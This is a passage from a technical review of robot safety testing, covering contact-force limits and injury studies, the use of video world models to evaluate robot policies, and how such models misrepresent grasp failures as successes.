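The chest and hand limits double for the first half second of contact, so the blow to the chest is acceptable. The force on the trapped hand and the face exceeds even twice the sustained limit. Keeping the force on the trapped hand below 140 newtons would require slowing the arm to 0.18 metres a second. Systems that stop the arm on contact react too slowly to reduce the first peak in force much, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024).

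For the trapped hand, the calculation follows Zanella and colleagues, who treat a body part that can't recoil as infinitely heavy. The specification's own formula doesn't cover this case, and *ISO/TS 15066* (2022) sets out four ways to interpret its rules for a sudden blow to a trapped body part. The rule for the robot's mass is also rough. Zanella and colleagues say it is often too cautious, but in some arm positions it underestimates the effective mass and so permits too high a speed. The force limits assume blunt contact, so the pressure limit matters much more if the gripper holds a fork.

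A rigid-body simulator may get the peak force of an impact wrong, but a tester can take the arm's speed and position just before contact from the simulation and use the formula to calculate the force. The result still depends on whether the simulated person was in a realistic place.

### Where the limits came from

The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz for DGUV, the German social accident insurance body. A machine pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults, aged 18 to 66, until they felt pain. Most of the force limits for blunt contact were estimates from earlier literature.

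*A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* describes an effort to replace those estimates. Researchers hit 112 volunteers with a padded pendulum, a little faster each time, until a blow hurt slightly. They also pinched the volunteers with a machine. They didn't test the neck muscle, because doctors feared nerve damage, so they estimated its limits from those for the temple.

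The study proposes limits at the 75th percentile of pain thresholds, the level that ISO/TS 15066 uses for its pressure limits. About three quarters of people like the volunteers would therefore feel slight pain at the limit. Earlier experiments suggest that bruising or swelling starts only at about three times the force that first causes pain.

But all the volunteers were of working age, and a medical check excluded anyone with a condition that might cause complications. These rules are sensible for a study that involves hitting people, and they fit a factory workforce. However, they mean the study provides little support for applying the limits in a care home or a nursery.

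### Crash dummies

Dummies can take blows that no volunteer should. Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, drove a wheeled robot into an adult dummy and a 15-kilogram child dummy. The robot weighed 60 kilograms alone and 133 with a dummy passenger. Sensors inside the dummies measured forces, accelerations and how far the chest caved in. For the head, the researchers used the head injury criterion,

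HIC = max { (t₂ − t₁) · [ (1/(t₂ − t₁)) ∫ a dt ]^2.5 },

where a is the head's acceleration in multiples of gravity and the integral runs from t₁ to t₂. The maximum is over all intervals of up to 15 milliseconds. Injury data then convert the score into a probability of serious injury.

When the robot hit the child dummy's head at 1.5 metres a second, the score was 44, which is very low. At 3.1 metres a second it was 549, which meant a 14 per cent chance of serious head injury. At the higher speed, a blow to the child's chest gave a 32 per cent chance of serious injury from the lighter robot and 51 per cent from the heavier one. The main risk for the adult was a broken shin, which had a 33 per cent chance of happening.

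The fall after the collision was dangerous even at low speed. In 7 of 14 trials, the child dummy's head hit the ground hard enough to probably cause a serious injury. However, a dummy can't try to keep its balance. Paez-Granados and Billard note that a healthy young adult might stay upright where an older person would fall, and that seeing the robot coming also helps. Estimating injury therefore requires a model of how the person reacts, including after the collision.

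The researchers modelled the impact mathematically to cover other body weights and robot materials. In the model, children had a 5 per cent risk of skull fracture at about 1.4 metres a second, and a rubber covering greatly reduced head injuries. Such models extend a few crash tests to many more cases, but injury data for young children are scarce. The adult dummy represented an average man, although older people and women break bones more easily.

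### A robot that falls on someone

An emergency stop usually makes an industrial arm safer, but cutting power to a humanoid makes it collapse, because it stays upright only by constantly moving its joints. Most robot standards assume machines that are fixed or stable when still, as IEEE (2025) notes in a report on humanoid standards. ISO is developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that balance actively. The standard was a committee draft in June 2026.

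A rough calculation shows the size of the hazard. Treat a humanoid 1.3 metres tall and weighing 35 kilograms, about the size of a Unitree G1, as a uniform rod tipping over about its feet. After it has tipped by an angle θ, its top moves at

v = √(3gL(1 − cos θ)),

where L is its height and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 30 degrees, the top is moving at 2.3 metres a second and has travelled 65 centimetres sideways. The effective mass at the end of a rod is a third of the total, or about 12 kilograms. If the robot's head hits an adult's chest at that point, the collision formula gives about 1,100 newtons, roughly four times the limit for a brief impact. Gravity supplies the energy, so switching off the motors wouldn't reduce it.

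*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded accident events involving people and humanoids into 12 types. Falling onto a person was the most common, with 18 events, and another 6 happened as a robot stopped or restarted. These counts don't give an accident rate because they don't include the hours robots ran without an accident.

Padding a humanoid may reduce the injuries it causes if it falls on someone. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026), a humanoid with soft protectors fell more than 30 times without visible damage. The protectors reduced the area of its surface under more than 10 megapascals of pressure from 675 to 143 square centimetres. But the study measured pressure on the robot, and 10 megapascals is far above the pressure at which people feel pain. To test for injury, researchers would have to drop the padded robot onto an instrumented dummy.

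### Children who lean in

In June 2026, a G1 humanoid robot performing martial arts at an amusement park in Xinjiang kicked a kindergarten boy in the stomach. The boy had leaned in close during a spinning kick, according to *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026), a report for The Asia Business Daily. He was reportedly not seriously hurt. Engineers said the robot was working as intended, according to *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026).

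In the basic social force model, a robot only repels people, so no simulated child would move closer to watch it. Collision-free rollouts therefore cover only people who keep their distance, no matter how many the tester runs. A policy trained with the same model may even learn that it never needs to slow down, because simulated people move out of its way.

Tests can also miss the harm caused by startling people. Eight of the 126 accident events in the list were startle reactions. Someone who jumps back from a robot and falls may never touch it, so a test that counts only collisions would record the rollout as safe. HuNavSim 2.0 has measures of danger and surprise, but it can apply them only to scripted reactions. For frail people, the models of movement, reaction and injury may all be wrong at once, since a person who walks slowly may also recover balance poorly and break bones easily.

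Testers can reduce the circularity by using different models of people for training and testing. The fall from 98.5 to 51 per cent in Habitat shows how much testing with a familiar partner can overstate a policy's performance. Testers can also script behaviour that violates the policy's assumptions, such as a child running towards the robot, but this only covers behaviour they have thought of.

Some safety rules need much less prediction. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) considers a humanoid putting a can on a table in a kindergarten, where a running child might bump the table and knock the can off. It proposes keeping the can at least 10 centimetres from the edge, whichever way the child runs. Zanella and colleagues similarly suggest assuming that any body part might be trapped, which removes the need to predict whether a person can pull away. But such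 caution slows robots. In the worked example, it would cut the arm's permitted speed near a hand from 1.4 to 0.18 metres a second.

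## Can a video-generating world model replace the simulator?

To test a robot near a running child in a physics simulator, someone has to build a virtual child, script its run and set the floor's friction. A world model needs none of this because it has learned from large amounts of video, much of it from robots. It outputs only images, but those are most of a generalist policy's input.

### One turn of the loop

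*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight policies for a one-armed robot in a world model. Each test begins with real photographs from three cameras, one of them on the robot's wrist. The policy receives the photographs, the instruction and the arm's joint angles, and returns a short sequence of joint speeds. A program calculates where these speeds would take the gripper and passes the positions to the world model, which generates the next frames for all three cameras. The policy then acts on the newest frame. After 30 seconds of video, a vision-language model scores the result, whereas other teams use human judges.

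Let x⁰ be the first photograph, aⁱ the motion at step i, and xⁱ the frame that follows it. The world model breaks the video down into single steps:

p(x¹, …, x^N | x⁰, a¹, …, a^N) = Π_i p(xⁱ | x⁰, …, xⁱ⁻¹, aⁱ).

Each factor is the probability of the next frame, given all the frames so far and the latest motion. To draw a frame from this distribution, the model starts with random noise and removes it in several passes. Two rollouts from the same photograph can therefore end differently, even if the policy behaves the same way both times.

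The RoboWorld model never receives the instruction. This seems sensible, because a video model given the instruction "put mug in sink" might tend to show a mug reaching the sink whatever the gripper does.

### Actions, cameras and drift

A world model has to show the consequences of one particular motion, including a bad one, whereas an ordinary video generator only has to make a plausible film. Developers therefore train world models on video paired with the robot's recorded movements, a method called action conditioning. *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026), a report from a humanoid-robot centre in Beijing, measured how much it matters in what form the model receives the actions. Without any actions, the generated frames matched real recordings with a score of 17.7 decibels, where higher is closer. Adding the joint angles as numbers raised the score to 19.2. Adding a moving stick figure of the arm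 instead, drawn from the camera's viewpoint, raised it to 21.3, and using both gave 22.3.

Even when frames look similar, they can contain a serious fault, in which the robot doesn't move as commanded but the objects react as though it had. *PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested six world models on a benchmark for such faults. The models scored 54 to 77 for following small changes in a command, but only 22 to 37 for showing how objects respond to pushes, pulls and drops. These scores measure different things, but they suggest that contact is harder to generate than the robot's own motion.

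The generated camera views also have to be consistent with each other. If the mug is in the gripper in the wrist view and on the table in the overhead view, the policy faces a situation that can't occur in reality. Google DeepMind's team tiled the views from four cameras into one picture so that their model would generate them together. Davies and colleagues' world model, PrimeSim, processes each view separately most of the time but regularly exchanges information between them. It also labels each view with its camera. Without the labels and the separate processing, PrimeSim's score for matching recorded frames fell from 24.6 to 16.3 decibels.

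Over a long rollout, the video drifts away from what could really happen. In training, the model predicts each frame from real earlier frames, but in a rollout it has only the frames it generated. A slightly blurred mug in one frame becomes part of the input for the next, and the errors build up. Errors build up in a similar way in policies trained by imitation.

Training the model on its own output helps, but it also teaches the model to follow commands less closely. If the generated gripper is a centimetre too high, for example, the recorded next frame no longer shows what the recorded command would do from that position. Jeon and colleagues mix real frames with frames that the model has partly generated. On the wrist camera, their measure of video error was 231 with the mixture, 259 without the partly generated frames and 294 without the real ones.

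Davies and colleagues instead train on whole episodes and give the model a memory of the first frame, a few older frames and the most recent ones. They tested it on simulated episodes lasting 61 to 105 seconds. When the model was trained on short clips, the match between its video and the recording fell by 18.3 decibels from the start to the end of an episode. Training on whole episodes cut the fall to 8.4 decibels, and the improved memory cut it to 6.0. In one rollout, a shoe reappeared in the same place after the robot's hand passed in front of it.

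### New scenes from an edited photograph

A video model is trained on footage that includes many towels, so it can simulate one without being given stiffness values. Testers can set up a scene by taking a photograph and change it by editing the photograph. However, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *Robotic Video World Models* that these models can make objects appear, vanish or deform in impossible ways.

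In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Google DeepMind team rebuilt edited scenes with real objects to check whether tests in those scenes can be trusted. They first trained Veo 2, Google's text-to-video model, further on recordings of robots doing many tasks. They then tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed tabletop robot, starting with ordinary scenes. The five tasks included putting grapes in one compartment of a box and a snack bar in the pocket of a lunch bag. The team created 80 combinations of scene and instruction by varying the object positions, clutter, backdrop and wording of the instruction, which sometimes had typing errors or was in another language. The world model generated eight seconds of video for each rollout, and people marked it as a success or a failure.

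In these ordinary scenes, the world model ranked the eight versions well, and its predicted success rates rose roughly linearly with the real ones but were too low. One likely reason is that errors in the video turn successes into failures more often than they turn failures into successes. For example, a banana that vanishes from the video can't reach the bowl, but an error will rarely move a dropped banana into it.

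To create the altered scenes, the team typed a description of each change into an image editor, which redrew the overhead view. Another version of Veo then generated matching views for the other three cameras. Each edit put a coloured cloth on the table, added a small soft toy, added a large soft toy, or replaced the object to be handled with an unfamiliar one. The team ran five versions of the policy in both the generated scenes and real copies of them. In all, the study used more than 1,600 real trials.

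For the version that did best in ordinary scenes, the world model predicted that the toys would do the least harm, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object the most, and the real trials showed the same order. Across the kinds of change, predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86 and a rank violation of 0.06, so at least one pair was in the wrong order. These figures are imprecise because there are so few points. This kind of prediction is still useful, and the physics simulator VLA-Arena got it wrong.

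The world model also compared versions of the policy well when the change was a cloth or a toy. With unfamiliar objects, every version did so badly that there was little to rank. That condition also used only five new objects, one for each task, so it says little about unfamiliar objects in general. (The team used edited scenes to look for dangerous behaviour too, including the reach for the red block beside a person's hand.)

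### From WorldGym to RoboWorld

Several groups had tried the idea earlier in 2025. *WorldGym* (2025) ran policies in an action-conditioned video model and had a vision-language model decide whether they succeeded. Its main test has 17 tasks with ten starting images each, and compares the results with success rates another team had measured on a real robot. WorldEval steers the video with a learned encoding of the policy's behaviour. 1X, which makes humanoid robots, described its own world model in a June 2025 report subtitled "Evaluating Bits, Not Atoms". Ctrl-World, from October 2025, added several camera views and a memory for longer rollouts.

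Choromanski and colleagues, whose Veo study added the altered scenes, say that WorldGym and Ctrl-World covered tasks much like those in the training data. Two groups then tried a wider range of ordinary scenes from RoboArena, the benchmark in which university laboratories choose their own tasks. They started their world models from RoboArena's photographs, ran the same policies and compared the results with RoboArena's real-world scores.

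The video company Runway used its world model GWM-Robotics to evaluate robot policies. In *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models*, Chen, Leavitt and colleagues (2026) generated 1,450 rollouts of eight policies and collected more than 16,000 ratings, with about ten people rating each rollout. The correlation with real scores was 0.95, and the rank violation was 0.033. The best and worst policies were ranked correctly, but some policies of similar ability were ranked in the wrong order. Runway tested only the ranking and says it is still working on accurate success rates.

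Jeon and colleagues generated 4,186 rollouts, also of eight policies, and reached a correlation of 0.989. By the approximation used earlier for physics simulators, eight policies make this compatible with anything from about 0.94 to nearly 1 for policies in general. Runway's 0.95 is compatible with 0.74 to 0.99. (The RoboArena scores that Jeon and colleagues used date from February 2026, before the reports of manipulation.)

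These results, on real and varied tasks, are at least as good as those of the best physics simulators. But the eight policies differ widely in ability, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The RoboWorld model had also trained on a large collection of recordings from the same robot set-up that RoboArena uses.

Jeon and colleagues then edited the photographs so that the robot appeared in places such as a spacecraft, an operating room and a mine. The correlation was still 0.970. However, they compared the generated rollouts with RoboArena's ordinary scores, since nobody had run the policies in a real mine. The result shows that the new surroundings barely changed the ranking inside the world model. If a real mine would change the ranking, the high correlation would be a sign that the world model had failed to predict that change.

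| World model | Compared with | Policies | Judge | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWM-Robotics | Real RoboArena trials | 8 | About ten people per rollout | 0.95 |
| RoboWorld | Real RoboArena trials | 8 | General vision-language model | 0.989 |
| PrimeSim | The LIBERO physics simulator | 8 | Image classifier trained for the tasks | 0.99 |
| Pelican-Sim 1.0 | The RoboTwin physics simulator | 5 | Vision-language model trained for the tasks | 0.994 |

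PrimeSim and Pelican-Sim 1.0 have the highest correlations in the table, but neither figure involves a real robot. Davies and colleagues ran eight policies from the same 300 starting scenes in PrimeSim and in LIBERO. PrimeSim ranked all eight in the same order as LIBERO, and its success rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. A simpler world model had an average error of 8.3 points and underestimated the best policy's success rate by 18 points, which is a problem because developers mostly need to choose between good policies.

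The experiment shows that PrimeSim can substitute for LIBERO. But LIBERO scores barely distinguished between the policies in the PolaRiS study, and a world model that copies LIBERO perfectly would share that weakness. Davies and colleagues say they haven't yet established PrimeSim as a simulator for physical robots and consider this the most important gap in their evidence.

Pelican-Sim's correlation of 0.994 comes from an easier test. Its developers recorded each policy's actions and replayed them in the world model, so the policies never had to react to generated images. They had also adapted the world model with 1,000 rollouts from the same five policies. This adaptation raised the correlation from 0.90 and cut the average error in success rates from 8.6 points to 2.4.

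This matters because developers usually want to test a new policy. According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a world model tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the video. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) describes more than 324,000 rollouts with seven world models, run to find out what makes a world model reliable for testing policies. Reliability depended on the training data, how the model receives actions, its memory and the choice of score.

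### Speed and cost

In the Pelican-Sim team's test, their world model took 19 seconds to produce a complete trajectory, and the RoboTwin simulator took 55, including rendering. These times exclude building the simulated scenes and training the world model, which used 32 high-end processors and about 8,000 hours of robot recordings. The comparison also doesn't cover a physics simulator running many scenes at once.

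World models differ greatly in speed. On one A100 graphics processor, PrimeSim generates about ten frames a second for each of three cameras, which is roughly real time because its video runs at ten frames a second. The released version of Ctrl-World generates fewer than one. Much of the difference arises because PrimeSim uses four denoising passes and Ctrl-World uses 50. When Jeon and colleagues cut Ctrl-World to four passes, it reached 5.7 frames a second. Going from 50 passes to four made PrimeSim nine times faster but somewhat less accurate, lowering its match to recorded frames from 26.2 to 24.9 decibels.

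A world model can save a lot of time compared with real trials. Jeon and colleagues needed 100 hours on an H100 processor for their 4,186 rollouts, or about 86 seconds each, including the time to run the policies. An AutoEval station would take about five days to run as many trials at the pace of its 24-hour run. With eight processors, the world model would finish in half a day.

A world model can already replace a physics simulator for ranking policies on short tabletop tasks, and it needs much less preparation for each new scene. Whether it can do so for longer tasks is less certain. GWM-Robotics and RoboWorld generate 30 seconds of video, while the Toyota robots had up to three minutes to core and slice an apple.

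A world model is a poor replacement for the simulator when the test is about damage. The programs that estimate breakage use contact forces from the simulator, and the safety monitors in ManiGuard use exact positions and angles, none of which a video contains. A person or program has to judge from the images whether a dropped plate survived, and a hard landing may look almost the same as a gentle one.

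### When the judge is wrong

A physics simulator can check whether the mug is in the sink by looking up its position. In a generated video, a judge has to decide, and the judge's mistakes become part of the policy's score. Let q be the share of generated rollouts that really show a success. If the judge recognises a success with probability a and mistakes a failure for a success with probability b, the measured success rate is

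S = aq + b(1 − q) = b + (a − b)q.

When a and b are the same for every policy, S rises in a straight line with q. The judge then ranks the policies correctly but gets their success rates wrong, and a correlation can't reveal the errors. Pelican-Sim's judge agreed with people on 91.4 per cent of 700 generated videos. If it makes both kinds of mistake about 9 per cent of the time, a policy that never fails scores 91 per cent and a policy that fails once in 100 rollouts scores 90. With a perfect judge, 300 rollouts without a failure would rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100. With these error rates, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between the two policies would require about 20,000 rollouts of each.

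Anyone who knows a and b can solve the equation for q. But 700 videos are only enough to estimate the judge's accuracy to within about two percentage points, so the correction can't recover a failure rate of 1 per cent.

A judge may also score some policies more strictly than others, which can change their ranking. Suppose one policy usually fails by leaving the mug balanced on the edge of the sink, and another by never picking it up. The judge will mistake the balanced mug for a success more often.

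Repeating the judgment removes only some errors. *World-Gymnast* (2026) explains that WorldGym's developers judge each rollout five times and use the majority verdict. If each verdict had an independent 20 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong only 6 per cent of the time. But if a blurred frame makes a mug look as if it is in the sink, all five verdicts are likely to be wrong. In WorldGym's released code, the judge receives only the first, middle and last of the 40 frames, according to *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026). If the mug hit the tap between those frames, more verdicts wouldn't reveal it.

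Jeon and colleagues designed their judge to separate the policy's mistakes from the world model's. It gives each rollout 0 to 5 points. A policy that has grasped the right object gets 4 points even if the object then vanishes, which would be a failure under success-or-failure scoring. The judge measures progress from the two fixed cameras and uses the wrist camera only to spot faults in the video, because most faults appear in its view. The table shows how well each scoring method reproduced RoboArena's ranking of the eight policies, where 1 is a perfect match.

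| How the judge scores a rollout | Rank correlation with RoboArena |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 points, progress judged from the fixed cameras | 0.970 |
| Success or failure only | 0.922 |
| 0 to 5 points, progress judged from all three cameras | 0.862 |

The ordinary correlation between the points and RoboArena's scores also depends on the judge. It was 0.989 with GPT-4o and 0.944 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. All these comparisons use the same eight policies, so the best figure may be partly due to a judge that happens to suit them. The points also aren't a success rate, since a policy can earn 4 of them without finishing the task. Because the judge scores the two halves of each video separately and keeps the higher score, a robot that puts the mug in the sink and later knocks it out still gets full marks.

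Errors in the video and errors in the judging can also cancel out. Suppose a policy would succeed in 50 of 100 real rollouts, but the world model generates videos of failure for five of those successes. If the judge then mistakes five failures for successes, the final score is still 50%, even though as many as ten individual results are wrong. Finding these errors requires comparing the judge's verdicts with people's and, separately, comparing each generated rollout with a real one from the same start.

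## Do world models show the failures that really happen?

In one recorded trial, a robot reached for a piece of fruit, closed its gripper and missed. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WorldOracle*, gave a world model the first image from that trial and the robot's motions, and the generated video showed the fruit in the gripper.

In a closed-loop test, such an error also changes what the policy does next. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *GroundedDream* that a policy may move on to carrying an object it failed to grasp, because the generated images show the object rising with the gripper. The rest of the rollout then looks like a task going well, so the test doesn't show whether the policy would have noticed the miss and tried again.

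### Why a closing gripper produces a held object

World models learn mostly from demonstrations, and people who collect demonstrations usually keep the successful ones. In these recordings, when a gripper closes around a fruit, the next frames nearly always show the fruit in it. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, call the result optimism bias, and describe it as a product of two influences:

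p(video | scene, action) ∝ p_prior(video | scene) · p_residual(video | scene, action).

The first factor is what usually happens in such a scene, and the second is how the particular motion changes those odds. Suppose the scene alone makes a successful grasp 50 times as likely as a miss, and the gripper's motion shifts the odds toward a miss by a factor of 10. A grasp is still 5 times as likely as a miss, so the model shows a grasp in five videos out of six.

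A short proof by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, explains why training may not correct this. Suppose the recordings contain only one action for each situation x, namely a = π(x). Take any predictor f(x, a) of success or failure, and define another that ignores the action:

h(x) = f(x, π(x)).

On the recordings, h makes the same predictions as f, so it fits them equally well. A low training error therefore can't show that a model has learned what a different action would do. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between predicting what usually follows and predicting what would follow if the robot acted differently. Real networks may do better than the proof suggests, since they can learn from similar situations in which the robot moved differently.

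### Replaying real attempts

Duan and colleagues tested seven world models on recordings of four tasks: picking fruit, hanging a towel, pouring water and pulling a drawer. In 275 of the test episodes, people did the tasks by steering a robot or with their own hands. Each of these episodes lasts about two minutes and contains several attempts, of which about 40 per cent fail. In another 60 episodes, the policy π0.5 controlled a real robot. The world model receives the first image and the recorded motions of an episode and generates a video from them. It replays the motions open loop, so no policy reacts to the video and the comparison tests only the world model.

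A vision-language model then checks the last generated frame of each attempt against what really happened, for example whether the gripper holds the green cup. A second score measures how closely the arm and the objects follow their real paths. The table gives both scores, out of 100, for the episodes people recorded on a two-armed robot made by AgiBot.

| World model | Correct outcomes, first 30 seconds | Correct outcomes, whole episode | Correct paths, first 30 seconds | Correct paths, whole episode |
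|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73 | 60 | 81 | 73 |
| IRASim | 56 | 42 | 54 | 38 |
| Ctrl-World | 51 | 38 | 57 | 29 |
| DreamDojo | 53 | 38 | 54 | 18 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53 | 33 | 67 | 25 |

All five models got worse over the longer episodes. On a combined score that also covers image quality around the gripper, Cosmos 3 fell from 54 to 27 and DreamDojo from 51 to 27, while GE-Sim 2.0 fell only from 74 to 63. These models had trained on recordings from the same robot in which about one attempt in five failed or was clumsy, so a moderate share of failures in the training data did not solve the problem.

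The models reproduced the arm much better than the objects. Over the first 30 seconds, IRASim scored 79 for the arm's path and 29 for the object's, and Cosmos 3 scored 89 and 45. A developer who checks a world model by watching whether the arm follows its commands would therefore overestimate the model's accuracy.

World models also sometimes show a failure where the real robot succeeded. In one episode the real robot closed all the drawers, but the generated arm left one open even though it followed the real arm's path closely. The outcome score counts both false successes and false failures, so it measures overall accuracy rather than a bias toward success.

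### Reason, stage and boundary

In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) again tested with policies in the loop and examined their failures in more detail. They ran the same policies from the same starting conditions in a world model and in a reference environment, either a physics simulator or a real G1 humanoid. The most detailed results come from the RoboTwin simulator and cover 20 tasks, five policies and 5,000 reference rollouts.

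The first test compares the reasons for failure in the world models with those in reality. Grabbing the basket when told to collect a cloth is a planning failure, while dropping the cloth is an execution failure. Across the seven world models, the frequencies of these two failures were off by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average. Errors this large could easily lead an engineer to conclude that a policy misunderstands instructions when it actually has a weak grip.

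The second test compares the stage at which a policy fails in the simulator and in the world model's videos. In a task of arranging blocks by size, a policy called FastWAM failed in 66 per cent of simulator rollouts while grasping the smallest block and in 16 per cent while placing a block. In DreamDojo's videos, the figures were 6 and 46 per cent. This difference is consistent with the world model turning missed grasps into successful ones, since more rollouts would then reach the placing stage and could fail there.

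For the third test, Zhang and colleagues looked for failure boundaries, where a small change in the scene turns success into failure. They moved, turned or resized an object step by step in the simulator and ran the policy ten times at each setting. They kept 60 pairs of neighbouring settings whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points, then ran the same policies at both settings in each world model.

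| What the world model should reproduce | Best of seven world models | Simulator run a second time |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in success rate between policies (correlation) | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Differences in where policies fail (correlation) | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Which setting is worse, after moving the object | 69% | 100% |
| Which setting is worse, after turning the object | 59% | 95% |
| Which setting is worse, after resizing the object | 76% | 100% |

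In 400 of the 420 comparisons (95.2 per cent), the world model understated the change in success. In one case, a policy's success at adjusting a bottle fell from 100 per cent to zero when the bottle's angle changed from −60 to −80 degrees. Of the seven world models, four predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 points.

The 95.2 per cent result shows that these models barely reflect changes that strongly affect the policy, but it doesn't show that they always err towards success. Because the team chose pairs with large changes, a world model that responded to the scene at random, or that showed failure everywhere, would usually understate those changes too. The boundary test also used only simulators as its reference. Nobody has yet mapped such boundaries on a real robot and checked whether a world model finds them.

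### Too optimistic or too pessimistic?

MiraBench directly tests whether world models are too optimistic. Yang and colleagues take a successful motion and spoil it in one of six ways, such as gripping too weakly or letting go too early, so a good world model should show a failure. The six model versions that receive the motion as numbers showed a failure in 13 to 49 per cent of cases. Models that receive a written description instead did so in 31 to 87 per cent, but their task is presumably easier because the text describes the failure.

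Further training on demonstrations made the smaller version of DreamDojo worse at preserving failures. The share it preserved fell from 49 to 23 per cent, while the share of ordinary tasks it completed rose from 14 to 92 per cent. A larger model didn't help either, as the version with seven times as many parameters preserved only 13 per cent of failures before that training.

MiraBench assumes that the spoiled motions fail. Xu and colleagues made the same kinds of change to motions in one set of simulated tasks, and 1,196 of the 1,680 altered motions still succeeded when run. Their changes may have been milder than MiraBench's, but if some of MiraBench's spoiled motions would also have succeeded, its figures overstate the bias.

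Optimism inflates the scores of weak policies most, because they have more failures that a world model can wrongly show as successes. Liu and colleagues found that Ctrl-World and the unrepaired version of their own model both overestimated success compared with a simulator, especially for weaker checkpoints. This made the policies look more alike than they were. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a baseline model. According to the line fitted to that model's results, a policy that succeeds 10 per cent of the time would score about 18 per cent, and one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time would score 91 per cent.

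Google DeepMind's Veo model ranked policies well but gave success rates that were too low, which looks like the opposite fault. The two findings fit together if a world model, like an imperfect judge, makes both kinds of error. If R is the real success rate, u the share of real failures that the video turns into successes, and w the share of real successes that it turns into failures, the generated success rate is

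S = (1 − w)R + u(1 − R).

This is too high when R is below u/(u + w) and too low when R is above it. If u and w are both 20 per cent, the same model gives a score of 32 per cent to a policy that really succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and 68 per cent to one that really succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

The fitted line in *DreamTrue* corresponds to a u of about 9 per cent and a w of almost zero. In the Veo tests, w must have had the larger effect. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* lists contact with small objects as a weakness of the model. This weakness could make many successful grasps look like failures, but the paper doesn't establish that it caused the low scores. The scoring also differed, since people judged the Veo videos, while GroundedDream used an automatic judge that raised the success rate by 3.2 points even on videos from the simulator itself.

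Even though the Veo model's average predicted success rate was too low, the model could have shown some missed grasps as successes and a larger number of successful grasps as failures.

### Training on failures

The obvious fix is to train the world model on more failures, which Xu and colleagues do with a method called CureWM. They take a successful demonstration and alter the motion from some point onwards, for example by opening the gripper early. They make the change at several strengths, run every version, and record what happens. They then train the world model on both the failures and the altered motions that still worked. The assumption in their proof no longer holds, because the recordings now contain several actions for the same situation.

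They tried it on a real arm that picks up a cup and puts it down, using 90 failed attempts and 55 successful ones. A program scored each generated video by checking whether its final images were closer to those of the real success or the real failure. For 30 motions that had failed in reality, a model trained further only on successes produced success-like videos for 27 (90 per cent), while CureWM did so for 10 (33 per cent). Three people who didn't know which model had made each video also judged 15 of the failures. A majority saw a success in 8 of the videos made by the model before this further training and in none of those made by CureWM.

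The improvement is too large to be luck, but it was measured on one cup task with one robot. Repairing the model on cups did not clearly improve it on cubes, and the team did not test whether the repaired model ranks policies better.

A model can also become less optimistic just by predicting failure more often, without becoming more accurate. In simulated tests with another type of world model, which outputs a score for success, CureWM cut the share of failures scored as successes from 80 per cent to between 30 and 43 per cent across four training runs. In the main run, the share of successes scored as failures rose from 31 to 38 per cent. On a set of longer tasks, the model scored only 2.5 per cent of failures as successes, but it also scored 99 per cent of successes as failures.

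The kind of failure also seems to matter. The gap between the average scores of good and bad actions was 0.124 with 140 failures made by altering demonstrations, and 0.014 with 140 ordinary policy failures. The two sets also contained different types of failure, so the shared beginnings may not fully explain the difference.

Collecting failures on hardware is slow and sometimes breaks things. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) uses simulated failures, and reports that they cut the error in predicted object motion by 28 per cent overall and by 35 per cent for objects not seen in training. The error on contacts where the gripper closes without securing the object fell by 18 per cent when such attempts were added to the training data. Recordings of successful holding still worked best for teaching the model that a well-gripped object stays put. A model trained on simulated failures presumably also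 learns the simulator's contact errors.

In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use no recordings of failures. They alter successful motions, have the world model generate several videos of each, and reward the videos that follow the motion and look physically plausible. But a plausible failure may not be the one that would really happen. If a gripper closes slightly off-centre, the mug might slip out, tilt or stay put, and videos of all three can look convincing.

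In a method they call physical dynamics alignment, Liu and colleagues compare each generated rollout with a recording of the same actions from the same starting point. They train a second network, the critic, to tell the two apart using features from a video model that capture how a scene changes. The critic processes several seconds at once because it often becomes clear whether a grasp held only when the arm lifts. They then train the world model to reduce the difference the critic measures.

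In the generated videos, a failed action sequence ranked above a successful one about 29 per cent of the time before the repair and about 15 per cent afterwards. The error in the object's position fell by 39 per cent. More than half of the improvement in ranking came from adding the policy's own rollouts, including its failures, and training the model on its own output. Most of the improvement in position came from the critic.

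### Good rankings and safety claims

A ranking depends on how policies do on average over a mix of scenes. A world model can get those averages right and still miss the angle at which the best policy stops working. RoboWorld's results closely matched the RoboArena scores, but that comparison involved no search for the conditions that turn success into failure. Yu and colleagues describe a mismatch between claim and evidence when people take a result that supports one use of a world model as support for a more demanding one.

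The world models that rank policies best may also find boundaries better. The seven tested in WorldFailBench also ranked policies poorly, with a correlation of 0.60 at best, and nobody has run the boundary test on RoboWorld or GWM-Robotics.

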